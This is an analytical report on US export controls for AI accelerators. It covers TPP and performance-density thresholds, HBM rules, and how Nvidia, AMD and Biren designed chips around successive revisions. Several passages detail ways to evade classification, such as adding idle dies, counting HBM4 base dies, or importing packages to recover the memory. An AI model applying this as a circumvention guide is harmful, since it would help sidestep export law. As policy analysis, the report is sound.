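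Three dies would allow 85 blocks. Four would allow 103, at which point the TPP limit of 4,800, rather than the density limit, sets the maximum. The weakened A100 at the start of this section also has 103 blocks, which fall under paragraph b on one die but would not fall under any paragraph if spread over four.

Using older designs does not always avoid the problem. The V100 dates from 2017, but its PD of 2.5 is above the lower threshold of 1.6. Two V100 dies in one package would have a TPP of 4,000 and fall under paragraph b. CSET is right that PD helps separate old chips from new ones, but the lower threshold treats a package of old dies much like a newer chip.

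Stacking makes the 3,000 square millimetres easier to fit. Four large dies laid side by side with their memory need an interposer several times the reticle limit. When compute dies sit on top of base dies, both layers count, so about 1,500 square millimetres of package space can hold all the area required. The MI300X already has 2,400 square millimetres of counted silicon without any effort to lower its performance density. AMD sold the MI308, a cut-down relative of the MI300X, in China. In April 2025 the US government told AMD and Nvidia directly that they needed licences for the MI308 and Nvidia's H20, so staying below the published thresholds does not guarantee that a chip can ship.

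### What the extra silicon costs

Adding silicon area to lower performance density does not help once a chip's TPP reaches 4,800, because paragraph a.1 has no density test. This limits chips that use the approach to less than a seventh of the TPP of a B200.

Getting that performance this way is also expensive, because at a PD of 1.6 each unit of TPP needs about twelve times as much silicon as in an H100. Some of this silicon can be very cheap, though. A die that needs only 26 of its 128 blocks to work can have many defects, so a maker could use dies it would otherwise throw away. It could also build the extra area on an older non-planar process.

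Packaging adds its own losses. If attaching each die succeeded 98% of the time, about 8% of four-die packages would fail, and each failure could waste good dies and costly memory. Data that stayed within a single die would now have to cross between dies, which takes more energy. The extra arithmetic circuits need not waste much power. A designer could switch most of them off, or run all of them slowly at a low voltage, which may use less energy per operation than running a quarter of them at full speed. If the circuits all ran slowly, the speed limit would have to be permanent, because TPP depends on the highest rate theoretically possible.

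Separate packages are often a better choice. Two single-die chips with 51 active A100 blocks each would have 102 blocks, almost as many as the four-die package, and would use half the silicon. They could not share a circuit board under CSET's reading of the rules, which counts the chips on a board together, but they could sit on separate boards in the same server. The four-die package is therefore worth its extra silicon mainly for work that suffers when data has to travel between boards, such as training a large model. Running a model that fits on one chip does not have this problem.

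### Idle dies and packages with no non-planar logic

The examples so far spread limited performance over dies that all do some work, but a designer could also add dies that do nothing. A die with a TPP of 4,000 and an area of 600 square millimetres has a PD of about 6.7, which puts it in paragraph a. With one identical but disabled die beside it, the PD would be about 3.3, which is in paragraph b. With four disabled dies, the PD would be about 1.3, and the package would appear to be uncontrolled.

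The text partly supports this calculation. The definition includes "all" the area of the relevant logic dies, with no exception for unused circuits, and exporters already count the disabled parts of an A100. The 2023 FAQ doesn't address a fully disabled die, and there are good reasons to expect BIS to object. Adding a die only to change the classification looks like evasion, which the EAR prohibit separately. If a customer could switch the disabled dies back on, their TPP would arguably count too, and the package with four of them would have a TPP of 20,000.

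A stricter reading would defeat the idea, because a single die can be an integrated circuit in its own right. BIS could test the working die by itself and find that it meets paragraph a.2. The same question arises at board level, because CSET applies its board-wide reading to PD as well as TPP. Taken literally, that reading would let a maker cut the PD of a packaged chip with the 600-square-millimetre die from 6.7 to about 1.5 by soldering it to a board with 2,000 square millimetres of non-planar networking logic.

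That result is unlikely to survive a challenge. In 2023 a commenter asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to exclude computers and assemblies that contained a single controlled chip, unless the maker had put it there to avoid a licence. BIS refused because the control on larger products had to prevent circumvention of the control on chips. It would therefore probably test the packaged chip before the board. The slower MI300X and the four-die A100 package would also pass this stricter test, because each of their compute dies would have a TPP well below 1,600. Designers who want a defensible result therefore have reason to spread performance evenly across the dies.

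Performance density cannot be calculated for a package with no non-planar logic, because the divisor, applicable die area, is zero. The FAQ tells exporters to exclude planar chiplets but does not cover a package in which every chiplet is planar.

Google's first tensor processor, made on a 28 nm planar process, has a TPP of about 740 on a die of at most 331 square millimetres. Six of these dies in one package would have a TPP of about 4,400. Planar area does not count, so the most natural conclusion is that the package has no PD and cannot meet any test that requires one. If planar area did count, the PD would be at least 2.2 and the package would fall under paragraph b. Someone could instead argue that PD grows without limit as the counted area shrinks towards zero, which would put the package in paragraph a.2, but it would be strange to treat the oldest technology most strictly.

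Something close to that happens if the package also contains a small modern die. TPP includes every processing unit in the package, even those on planar silicon, while the area includes only non-planar logic. Adding a 50-square-millimetre input/output die on a 12 nm process to the six old dies would give a PD of about 88, more than four times the H100's, and the package would clearly fall under paragraph a. The formula works properly only if the area includes the dies that do the arithmetic. This is true of practically every accelerator on the market, which may be why BIS has not needed to deal with the exceptions.

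### What designers can gain within the limits

Limits on TPP and PD constrain how much arithmetic a chip can do in a given area, but not every feature that makes it useful for AI. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) measured how much room this leaves chip designers. They identified the chip features that the rules limit or have limited, including communication speed, which BIS stopped limiting in 2023. They then searched for the best compliant designs and compared them with a restricted device on inference, which means running a trained language model.

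Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the user's whole prompt. In decoding, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The best compliant designs were 4% faster than the baseline in prefill and 27% faster in decoding.

The difference is consistent with earlier work. *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (Atmer, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes prefill as limited by computing speed and decoding as limited by memory. A rough calculation shows why memory limits decoding. To produce one token for one user, a chip has to read nearly all of the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Each 16-bit weight is two bytes and needs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the chip performs about one operation per byte it reads. An A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory can perform about 150 operations in the time it takes to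 read one byte, so its arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time when it decodes for a single user.

With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the chip can use each weight 1,000 times after reading it once, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Serving many users together has a similar effect on decoding, which is why data centres do it, but long conversations and limited memory restrict how many they can serve at once.

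Under a TPP cap, designers can therefore do little to speed up prefill except keep the arithmetic circuits busier. They can speed up decoding by improving the memory system, which neither TPP nor the thresholds in paragraphs a and b measure. The density test may even encourage this, because a designer who has to include 3,000 square millimetres of logic to stay below a PD of 1.6, and cannot use it for more arithmetic, may as well use it for cache and connections to memory. The slower MI300X described above would have less computing power than an A100, but if AMD kept its memory unchanged, it could read data about 2.6 times as fast as the A100.

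A 27% improvement is useful but modest. Nvidia's H200, an ordinary update to the H100, has the same TPP but about 43% more memory bandwidth, the resource that matters most for decoding. No one has built Ning and Wentzlaff's designs, which are only models. Still, their result suggests that the thresholds restrict training and the processing of long prompts more than they restrict generating answers. This may have been acceptable to BIS, which wrote the 2023 rule mainly with the training of advanced models in mind.

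Ning and Wentzlaff argue that policymakers should start from a chip's architecture and rely less on theoretical computing speed. They propose adding architectural limits to the existing measures. TPP alone is a poor predictor because two chips with the same TPP can perform very differently on real work, as the decoding results show. When Ning and Wentzlaff combined TPP with architectural limits, the spread in performance among chips that scored alike became up to 42.4 times narrower. A rule based on such a combination could have a threshold closer to the chips that cause concern and would catch fewer others by accident.

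Ning and Wentzlaff also want to replace the test of whether a chip is "designed or marketed" for data centres. According to CSET, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and compliance lawyers look for features such as a high-bandwidth connection socket and at how the company describes the product in press releases and datasheets. But a company controls its own marketing, and a buyer can put a gaming card in a data centre however it is marketed. Ning and Wentzlaff suggest that rules could instead describe an architecture that suits games and is inherently poor at AI. Makers could then sell such chips freely without anyone having to judge the makers' intentions. The proposal responds to BIS, which asked the public in 2023 how to refine the exclusion to cover more chips that are of no concern for training large AI systems.

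The best result they obtained was 42.4, for designs that nobody had optimised against the new measure. If a combined limit became law, designers would look for the fastest chip it allowed, as Nvidia did after the 2022 rule. The advantage over TPP would probably shrink, but it might not disappear, because a limit on several features leaves fewer ways around it than a limit on one.

Architectural limits would also need rules for packages with several dies. If BIS limited cache, for example, it would have to decide whether to measure the cache per die or per package, and whether to count a separate SRAM die. BIS made the same choices for area in 2023 and would have to make them again for each feature it added.

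## How high-bandwidth memory is treated outside and inside a package

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rule. It has about 15% of the H100's TPP but reads its memory about 19% faster. The H20 can be faster than the H100 when a language model is answering one user at a time, although it is far weaker by TPP and PD, neither of which accounts for memory. BIS has controlled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) separately since December 2024, but that control usually stops applying once a packager joins the memory to a processor.

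### Bytes moved per token

Suppose a model has 70 billion weights, each stored in one byte. To produce one token, an H20 chip reads all 70 gigabytes from memory and performs about 140 billion operations. Its memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes a second, so the reading takes 17.5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes less than half a millisecond. The two can overlap, but the reading time still limits the chip to about 57 tokens a second.

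| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,800 | 2,370 |
| PD | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 3,350 | 4,000 |
| Time to read 70 gigabytes (milliseconds) | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| Time for the arithmetic (milliseconds) | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| Most tokens per second for one user | 48 | 57 |

The H20's lead over the H100 shrinks as more people use the chip at once, because each reading of the weights then produces a token for every user. At about 44 simultaneous short conversations, the H20's arithmetic circuits limit its speed and the H100 overtakes it.

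Long conversations make memory more important again. The chip also has to read a cache of results from earlier in each user's conversation, and users with different conversations cannot share a cache. In Meta's Llama 3 model of this size, the cache uses about 0.33 megabytes per token. With eight users who are each 10,000 tokens into a conversation, the chip reads about 96 gigabytes in total to produce eight tokens, or 12 gigabytes per token. On an H200, the reading still takes roughly 30 times as long as the arithmetic.

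Adding more HBM doesn't change a chip's TPP, which counts only arithmetic, or its PD, which leaves out the memory's area. The January 2026 licensing rule has a memory bandwidth limit, but that limit affects how BIS reviews an application, not whether the chip needs a licence.

### The control on separate stacks

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added HBM to the list as 3A090.c. BIS aimed the rule largely at Chinese chipmakers, whose AI processors relied on imported HBM. It wanted to slow China's attempts to make its own AI processors, which can't use their full computing power without fast enough memory.

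The test is a ratio:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimetres

A stack of high-bandwidth memory falls under 3A090.c if its bandwidth density, meaning its bandwidth divided by its area, is greater than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An HBM3 stack has 1,024 data connections, each carrying up to 6.4 billion bits a second, for a total of about 819 gigabytes a second. It covers about 110 square millimetres, so its density is about 7.4.

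| Memory | Bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Approximate area (mm²) | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR6, used on graphics cards | 64 | 168 | 0.4 |
| HBM2 | 256 | 92 | 2.8 |
| HBM2E | 461 | 110 | 4.2 |
| HBM3 | 819 | 110 | 7.4 |

The area used to calculate memory bandwidth density has to mean the footprint of the stack, although the note to 3A090.c does not use that word. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold, which is true only if the footprint counts. An HBM3 stack with eight memory dies on a base die contains about 990 square millimetres of silicon, and dividing by that total would give a density of 0.8, which would put the stack outside the control. For performance density (PD), by contrast, exporters add up the area of every level of stacked logic.

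BIS limited memory bandwidth density rather than total bandwidth for much the same reason that it added performance density for processors. Under a limit on bandwidth per stack, a designer could have used more, smaller stacks at little extra cost. A density limit still covers those stacks, because halving a stack's area and bandwidth leaves its density unchanged. The threshold is also too low to leave designers much useful bandwidth. A stack with HBM3's footprint could deliver at most 220 gigabytes a second without exceeding it, and eight such stacks would have less than half the H20's bandwidth.

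The control covers any dynamic random-access memory (ordinary computer memory) that exceeds the threshold, whether or not it follows the industry's HBM standards. It does not measure capacity, even though the rule lists capacity among the reasons HBM matters. If a stack comes in its own package, the exporter calculates its density using the package's area. This method shares a weakness with PD, because a larger package lowers the density without slowing the memory. An HBM3 stack would need a package of about 410 square millimetres, nearly four times its own footprint, to bring its density down to the threshold. BIS could treat a package that size as evasion if it had no other purpose.

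The December 2024 rule required a licence to send these stacks to Macau or a country in Group D:5, or to a company headquartered there that takes delivery elsewhere. BIS presumes approval for shipments into those countries when the recipient's headquarters and ultimate parent are outside them, and otherwise presumes denial. Two of the three main producers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that the rule covers foreign-made stacks through the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. According to Morrison Foerster, the data-centre control of November 2026 leaves out 3A090.c. This probably matters little, because data centres use HBM as part of a finished accelerator.

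### The licence exception for packaging

Some US and allied companies have their chips packaged in China, so the rule includes a licence exception, also called HBM. It covers only stacks with a density below 3.3. Based on the figures in the table, HBM2 at 256 gigabytes a second qualifies but HBM2E does not.

The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or a country in Group A:5, a list of close US partners, and must not have a parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The designer of the finished chip has to buy the memory directly, and the exporter has to ship it straight to the packaging site. Distributors can't take part, and the site can't be at a facility that makes advanced chips in Macau or a D:5 country.

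The remaining conditions depend on who owns the packaging site. If the owner is headquartered in the United States or a listed partner country, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires the site to confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the product to the designer. Any other site has to return the finished packages to the exporter, which counts the stacks inside them. A difference of more than 1% between the stacks sent and returned is a red flag, and the exporter has to resolve it before shipping again. If the exporter can't, it must report the difference to BIS within 60 days.

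For either kind of site, the finished product must generally stay below the 3A090 thresholds for processors. A separate temporary licence allows some products above those thresholds, but the December 2024 rule set the licence's HBM provisions to expire on 31 December 2026.

These checks can detect a packager that keeps some of the memory. They end when the designer receives the finished chips, so they can't detect whether anyone removes the memory later.

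### The order of assembly

The note to 3A090.c excludes a package that combines memory stacks with a logic die if "the dominant function of the co-packaged integrated circuit is processing". Regulators assess such a package as a processor, by its TPP and PD. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that the rules for the finished product adequately covered the memory inside it.

The same memory can therefore need a licence before packaging and not after. Take six HBM3 stacks, with a combined bandwidth of about 4,900 gigabytes a second, slightly more than an H200:

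| Item sent to a Chinese company | Classification |
|---|---|
| Six separate stacks | 3A090.c |
| Six stacks, each fixed to a die that only controls its connections | 3A090.c |
| One package with the stacks and a data-centre processor with a TPP of 1,500 | Outside 3A090 |
| One package with the stacks and a data-centre processor with a TPP of 5,000 | 3A090.a |

The second row follows from another sentence in the note, which says that HBM remains controlled when it is attached to "a logic integrated circuit designed as a control interface". Without that sentence, an exporter could avoid 3A090.c by adding a die that did no real processing.

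Whether the weaker processor in the third row needs a licence can depend on where it is packaged. If the designer has it packaged in Taiwan, 3A090.c does not require a licence to ship the stacks there, and no part of 3A090 requires one to ship the finished chip on to China. If a Chinese firm packages it in China, the stacks need a licence. HBM3 is too dense for the licence exception, and BIS presumes denial for a Chinese company. This difference in treatment fits the aim of slowing Chinese chipmakers, but it does not limit the memory bandwidth that Chinese buyers can get in weak processors.

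BIS has dealt with that problem case by case. The US government's April 2025 licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 also covered any other Nvidia chip for China that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, communication speed or a combination of the two. Such a requirement binds the company that receives it and doesn't change the published thresholds for other companies.

The rule includes no test for deciding which function is dominant. In a package with eight stacks and one small processor, memory might account for most of the silicon and most of the cost, while the customer buys the product for its processing. Processing is obviously the dominant function of an Nvidia accelerator, but the choice is less obvious for memory that does some arithmetic itself. Samsung has built an HBM2 stack with circuits that perform 1.2 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 19. Memory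 is clearly its main function, so it should stay under 3A090.c. As makers add more computing power to memory, though, no published threshold determines when processing becomes the dominant function.

### Reports of memory recovered from packages

In April 2025, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Samsung HBM2E had reached China in packages with a cheap logic die. The firm said the packages were weak enough to ship legally, and that Chinese companies could then remove the memory and use it in their own products. The claim came from a private firm, not a court case or a BIS finding.

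Importing packaged chips for their memory is a plausible way around the rules. HBM2E can't enter China under the licence exception, but a package assembled elsewhere is judged by its processor. If the buyer only wanted the memory, the logic die would not need to be useful. A useless die might give BIS grounds to argue that processing was not the package's dominant function, but BIS would have to look beyond the TPP and PD on the datasheet.

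Once removed, the memory is also controlled again under 3A090.c as a separate stack. The licence requirement covers transfers within China as well as shipments into it, so a company that sold the recovered stacks to a Chinese chipmaker would need a licence if US law still applied to them. BIS has little practical ability to enforce this inside China. An exporter that knew about the plan in advance could also be liable, but proving that knowledge would be harder than measuring a chip's technical properties.

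BIS has not changed the test to close the gap. Morrison Foerster's list of changes in the November 2026 rule includes none to how packaged HBM is treated. A stricter test could also apply 3A090.c to any package that falls outside 3A090.a and .b and contains memory above the density threshold. That would cover the packages SemiAnalysis described, but it would also cover ordinary products. BIS acknowledged in the December 2024 rule that some consumer electronics contain HBM and would not otherwise raise concerns about advanced AI.

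### What the HBM4 base die counts as

Every HBM stack has a base die at the bottom, which connects the memory dies above it to the processor. Until recently, memory companies made the base die on much the same process as the memory, with planar transistors, so it could not add to PD's applicable die area even if someone called it logic.

HBM4, the newest generation, changes this. According to AnandTech's *TSMC Readies Next-Gen HBM4 Base Dies, Built on 12nm and 5nm Nodes*, TSMC prepared two versions of the base die on its logic processes, both with non-planar transistors. The 5 nm version needs about 39% of the area of the 12 nm one for the same circuits, and about 35% of the power at the same speed. Samsung uses its own 4 nm logic process. According to an account of its reasoning on bubbles.town, the connection to the processor already took up the most space on the base die, and adding more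 data pins would have increased both the space and the power needed.

DIGITIMES's *Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron's diverging approach to HBM4 base dies* reports that the three memory makers source their base dies differently. SK Hynix buys its base dies from TSMC, while Micron chose to make its first HBM4 base dies on its own memory process. If non-planar base dies counted as logic, the same processor could have a lower PD with Samsung's memory than with Micron's.

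Counting HBM base dies could change a processor's classification. A data-centre processor with a TPP of 4,000 and 1,600 square millimetres of counted silicon would have a PD of 2.5 and fall under 3A090.b. If eight HBM4 stacks were added and each one's 120-square-millimetre base die were counted, the total area would be 2,560 square millimetres and the PD about 1.56, just low enough to fall outside 3A090.b. Yet the package would have about 16,000 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, roughly twice as much as a B200.

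The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) exclude all HBM area from performance density (PD) as "memory, not logic", which weighs against counting the base die. But BIS wrote that answer before HBM4, when leaving out the base die made no difference. BIS's note to 3A090.c also uses the term "logic integrated circuit" for an interface die attached to HBM, so an exporter could argue that the base die is logic even though the complete stack is memory. Excluding the base die is still the better reading for PD, because it follows BIS's stated reason and prevents designers from lowering PD by adding memory.

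The same question arises when a foundry or packager estimates the number of transistors in a package to show that a die is not a controlled AI chip. Counting the base die makes this harder to show. Under the definition, the total includes every die in the final package that is a logic circuit made at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors. At typical published densities, a 120-square-millimetre base die would have about 4 billion transistors on TSMC's 12 nm process and about 17 billion on its 5 nm process. Two of the 5 nm dies would exceed the 30 billion limit even without the processor's transistors.

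The definition does not exclude HBM, and the 2023 answer concerned only PD. To be cautious under both tests, a packager would therefore include the base dies in the transistor count and leave them out of the area. That is hard to reconcile with the wording, since both definitions depend on whether the die is "logic".

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents the US chip industry, made seven requests to BIS about the foundry rules, none of which deals with base dies. It asked BIS not to count "dummy" transistors, which only help to keep manufacturing even across the die. It also asked for an exemption for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors. If BIS was worried about small chips with HBM, the association suggested, it could limit the exemption to chips without HBM or an equivalent capability, such as a die-to-die connection. A 12 nm base die would have fewer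 than 10 billion transistors, but it is made to be joined to HBM, so it is unclear whether the narrower exemption would help its maker.

Custom base dies make classification harder still. A designer could move the memory controllers from the processor to the base dies. If this shrank an 800-square-millimetre processor by 100 square millimetres and the base dies' area did not count towards PD, PD would rise by about 14% with no increase in computing speed. A designer could also put arithmetic circuits in the base dies. These would count towards TPP whether or not the dies' area counted towards PD. If each of the eight base dies in the earlier example performed 10 trillion 16-bit operations a second, they would add 1,280 to the package's TPP. This would bring it to 5,280, and the package would fall under 3A090.a whatever its PD.

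## How each rule revision changed which chips were controlled

In October 2022, BIS began controlling AI chips based on both computing performance and communication speed. A year later, it dropped communication speed and added performance density (PD). In January 2026, it added memory bandwidth to its licensing policy for processors. Nvidia responded to each of the first two rules by making chips for China that stayed just below the new limits.

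### October 2022: two conditions at once

The first version of 3A090 covered a chip only if its performance, calculated much as TPP is now, reached 4,800 and it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security measured this transfer rate "over all inputs and outputs", adding both directions together but excluding connections to volatile memory such as HBM. Links to other accelerators and to the server's CPU therefore counted.

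Both limits were close to the A100's figures. The chip's TPP is 4% above the performance limit. NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs, carries exactly 600 gigabytes a second on the A100, and the link to the CPU adds about 64.

The government seems to have had particular products in mind. At a BIS briefing that month, a questioner asked about letters that Nvidia and AMD had reportedly received several weeks earlier, which affected the A100, H100, MI250 and MI250X, according to the companies' public statements. In *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022), Kendler would not comment on individual letters but replied that the October rule now governed. Kendler also said that BIS had written the controls to cover only the most advanced chips then in existence.

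Because a chip had to meet both conditions, a designer could take it out of 3A090 by making it miss either one. Reducing computing performance would have slowed almost every AI task, while slower links would have affected only work spread over several chips.

### The A800 and H800

Nvidia made versions of the A100 and H100 with the same total processing performance (TPP) but slower links to other chips. The A800, announced in November 2022, has the A100's TPP of 4,992 but only 400 gigabytes a second (GB/s) of NVLink bandwidth, or about 464 GB/s including the CPU link. The H800 followed in 2023 with the H100's TPP of 15,800, but its NVLink bandwidth was cut from 900 to 400 GB/s, for a total of about 528 GB/s with the CPU link. Neither chip met the 3A090 test, so neither needed a licence for ordinary sales to China.

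Slower links matter most in training, when many chips work on the same model and exchange results at every step. Suppose a training step takes 100 milliseconds on H100s, and the chips spend 10 of those waiting for data over NVLink. On H800s the same transfers would take 22.5 milliseconds, so the step would take 12.5% longer.

Software can hide some of this delay by doing arithmetic while data is moving. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processor blocks on each chip, about 15%, to manage communication. The remaining blocks still had far more computing power than an A100, which BIS had set out to control.

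### Biren's BR100 and links inside a package

The 600-gigabyte test was hard to apply to a package with several dies, such as the BR100 from Biren, a chip designer in Shanghai. The BR100 has two compute dies, which TSMC made on a 7 nm process, and Biren's BR104 has one. SemiAnalysis' *How China’s Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions* gives each die a speed of 1,024 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the BR100 has a TPP of about 16,400 and the BR104 about 8,200. Both are well above 4,800, so whether TSMC could make them for Biren without a licence depended on their communication speed.

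The original BR100 had eight external links of 64 gigabytes a second each, plus 128 for its connection to the server. According to SemiAnalysis, Biren responded to the rule by removing one link:

- with eight links: 8 × 64 + 128 = 640 gigabytes a second
- with seven links: 7 × 64 + 128 = 576 gigabytes a second

This calculation leaves out the connection between the two dies, which carries 896 gigabytes a second. That connection is internal if the whole package is the integrated circuit, but it should count as input and output if each die is a separate integrated circuit. Each die would then exceed both limits on its own, however many external links Biren removed.

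The text could support either reading, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists both single dies and multichip circuits as examples of integrated circuits. SemiAnalysis noted at the time that the rule left this unsettled. BIS's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023), published three months after the rule, contained no answer either.

The package reading fits better with how BIS adds up performance, but it would have weakened the test considerably. A designer could have put eight powerful dies in one package, connected them at any speed, and kept the external links at 599 gigabytes a second. 3A090 would not have covered that package, however high its performance. The package would also have had less need for external links than a smaller chip does, because more of the communication would take place inside it.

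Links that a maker had switched off were also difficult to classify. The rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed speed, so a link that a customer could turn back on should have counted. But under the notes, a chip was presumed to have the highest speed its maker claimed in a manual or brochure, and Biren changed the figures on its website. SemiAnalysis argued that the US government could not check whether the eighth link was disabled.

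SemiAnalysis raised the same objection to the BR104, whose die still has the circuits for the fast connection. It suggested that Chinese packaging firms could take BR104s apart and join the dies in pairs to make BR100s. This would be possible only if the connection still worked and the dies survived removal, and SemiAnalysis gave no example of anyone doing it.

Accounts of what TSMC decided rest largely on anonymous sources. According to early reports described in eeNews Europe's *Chip war sees TSMC stop work on Chinese AI chip*, TSMC and Biren had concluded that both products were below the threshold. Bloomberg then cited an unnamed person who said TSMC had reached no conclusion but had stopped supplies for the time being. Tom's Hardware's *China's Largest GPU Developer Slashes Headcount Due to U.S. Sanctions* reported that TSMC would not ship the chips until it could verify that they complied.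 The ambiguity hurt Biren because TSMC would have shared the liability for misclassifying the chips.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the communication test, which put both Biren chips in 3A090 on performance alone. It also added Biren to the Entity List, so supplying the company with goods under US jurisdiction requires a licence. In January 2026 BIS addressed whether links within a package count, though for licence applications rather than classification. Exporters applying to ship certain chips to China now have to report "interconnect bandwidth", which excludes links to other circuits in the same package. By that definition, the redesigned BR100's figure would be 576 GB/s.

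### October 2023: TPP and performance density

The new test covered any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, whatever its communication speed, so the A800 and H800 became subject to 3A090.a. The added density tests also covered some chips with a lower TPP. In a passage quoted by Export Compliance Daily, BIS explained that chips below the 2022 limits were "still useful for training advanced AI".

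The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also wanted a simpler calculation. Commenters had complained that the 2022 rule did not define an "operation", and one asked how to calculate the transfer rate. BIS replied that it "retains this parameter", although the new 3A090.a and .b have no transfer-rate limit. The reply may be left over from an earlier draft.

The rule was due to take effect on 17 November 2023, 30 days after its release. BIS had defended short delays by pointing out that longer ones would give Chinese buyers time to stockpile. Within a week of the release, the government told Nvidia to apply the new requirement immediately to five data-centre chips: the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S.

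Nvidia then designed three more data-centre chips for China. Published specifications put each of them just below a different limit.

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | PD | Nearest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.91 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.14 | PD of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 294 | 5.25 | TPP of 1,600 |

The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 (148 × 16). That is 1.3% below 2,400, the TPP from which 3A090.b applies a performance density threshold of 1.6. The H20's density is far above that threshold, so the chip would have fallen under 3A090.b if it had performed 150 trillion operations a second.

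The H20 also needs its large die, because with the same TPP on 740 square millimetres or less, its density would have been at least 3.2 and paragraph b would have covered it. Nvidia therefore had to use nearly as much silicon as in the H100 to deliver 15% of the H100's TPP. Gaming cards fall outside 3A090.a and .b if their TPP is below 4,800, so Nvidia made the RTX 4090D with a TPP of about 4,700.

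With the communication test gone, Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full NVLink speed of 900 gigabytes a second. The H800 had nearly the opposite design, with all of the H100's arithmetic performance but less than half its link speed.

### April 2025: a requirement with no published threshold

BIS imposed the April 2025 requirement through direct notices to Nvidia and AMD, without amending 3A090 to cover the H20. Nvidia's notice covered the H20 and any other chip for China that matched its memory bandwidth, its communication speed or a combination of the two.

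According to Nvidia, the government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The H20 performs about 44 trillion 32-bit operations a second, so about 4,500 of them would reach the 200 petaflops in the EAR's definition of a supercomputer. At two eight-GPU servers per rack, they would also fit within the definition's volume limit. An exporter already needed a licence if it knew its chips were going into such a machine. After the notice, the government no longer had to show what Nvidia knew about each buyer.

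A notice of this kind gives designers no exact limit to design just below, but it also gives other companies no published test to follow. "A combination of the two" may or may not cover a chip with three-quarters of the H20's memory bandwidth and all of its link speed, and only BIS can decide. The 2022 letters caused the same problem, because computer makers that used the affected chips had not received letters and did not know whether the restrictions applied to them. BIS replaced those letters with a general rule within weeks, but it has not turned the 2025 notices into a new threshold.

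Three months after stopping shipments of Nvidia's H20, the administration assured the company that it could resume them, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The administration didn't need to amend a regulation, because officials could keep the licence requirement in place and approve the applications.

### January 2026: limits on what BIS will consider

On 8 December 2025, according to JD Supra, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, and AMD the MI325X, to China in return for a 25% fee to the US government. Both chips are far more powerful than the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026 with a rule on case-by-case review. To qualify for that review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

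The H200 is about a quarter below both the TPP and memory bandwidth limits. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, or 0.4% below the limit, and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. BIS appears to have set the TPP limit to fit a chip AMD was already selling, whereas in earlier rounds Nvidia had designed chips to fit under a published limit.

A chip must be below both limits to qualify for case-by-case review, whereas under the 2022 rule a chip escaped control if it fell below either of that rule's two limits. A designer therefore cannot keep one feature at full strength by reducing the other.

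BIS wrote the memory definition with packages in mind. In the MI325X, for example, the compute dies reach the HBM through input/output dies, so a maker might have argued that this was communication between chips and not memory access. The notes prevent this by requiring exporters to count all bandwidth to DRAM (ordinary computer memory, including HBM) except what is part of interconnect bandwidth, which never includes links inside the package. Bandwidth to memory over an external link can count as interconnect bandwidth instead, and the rule sets no maximum for interconnect bandwidth. Exporters must still report that figure, so officials could refuse a chip that depended heavily on outside memory.

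Several further conditions apply:

- The chips must leave from the United States, after an independent US laboratory has tested a sample of each shipment. Chips sent directly from Taiwan do not qualify.
- The total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau cannot exceed half the total TPP of the same product shipped to US customers for use in the United States.
- The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay US orders or divert foundry capacity from similar or better chips for US users.
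- The exporter must report the Chinese buyer's security measures and list certain remote users, and military end uses are excluded.

The rule's summary also limits the policy to products already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The amended regulations do not repeat that condition, but the 50% limit has much the same effect. A chip made only for China has no US sales, so its export limit is zero.

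The policy covers only users located in China and Macau. BIS still presumes denial when a Chinese company wants the same chips for a data centre abroad. It expected the change to add about 100 licence applications a year.

### Seven chips under each version

The table applies each version of the rule to the same seven products, including some that did not exist when BIS wrote the earlier versions. Communication speed includes the link to the CPU. The last column shows whether a chip is within the two numerical limits for case-by-case review. Case-by-case review does not remove the need for a licence.

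| Chip | TPP | Communication speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | October 2022 | October 2023 | April 2025 | January 2026 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 664 | 2,039 | Licence | Licence | Licence | Within both |
| H100 | 15,800 | 1,028 | 3,350 | Licence | Licence | Licence | Within both |
| H800 | 15,800 | 528 | 3,350 | No licence | Licence | Licence | Within both |
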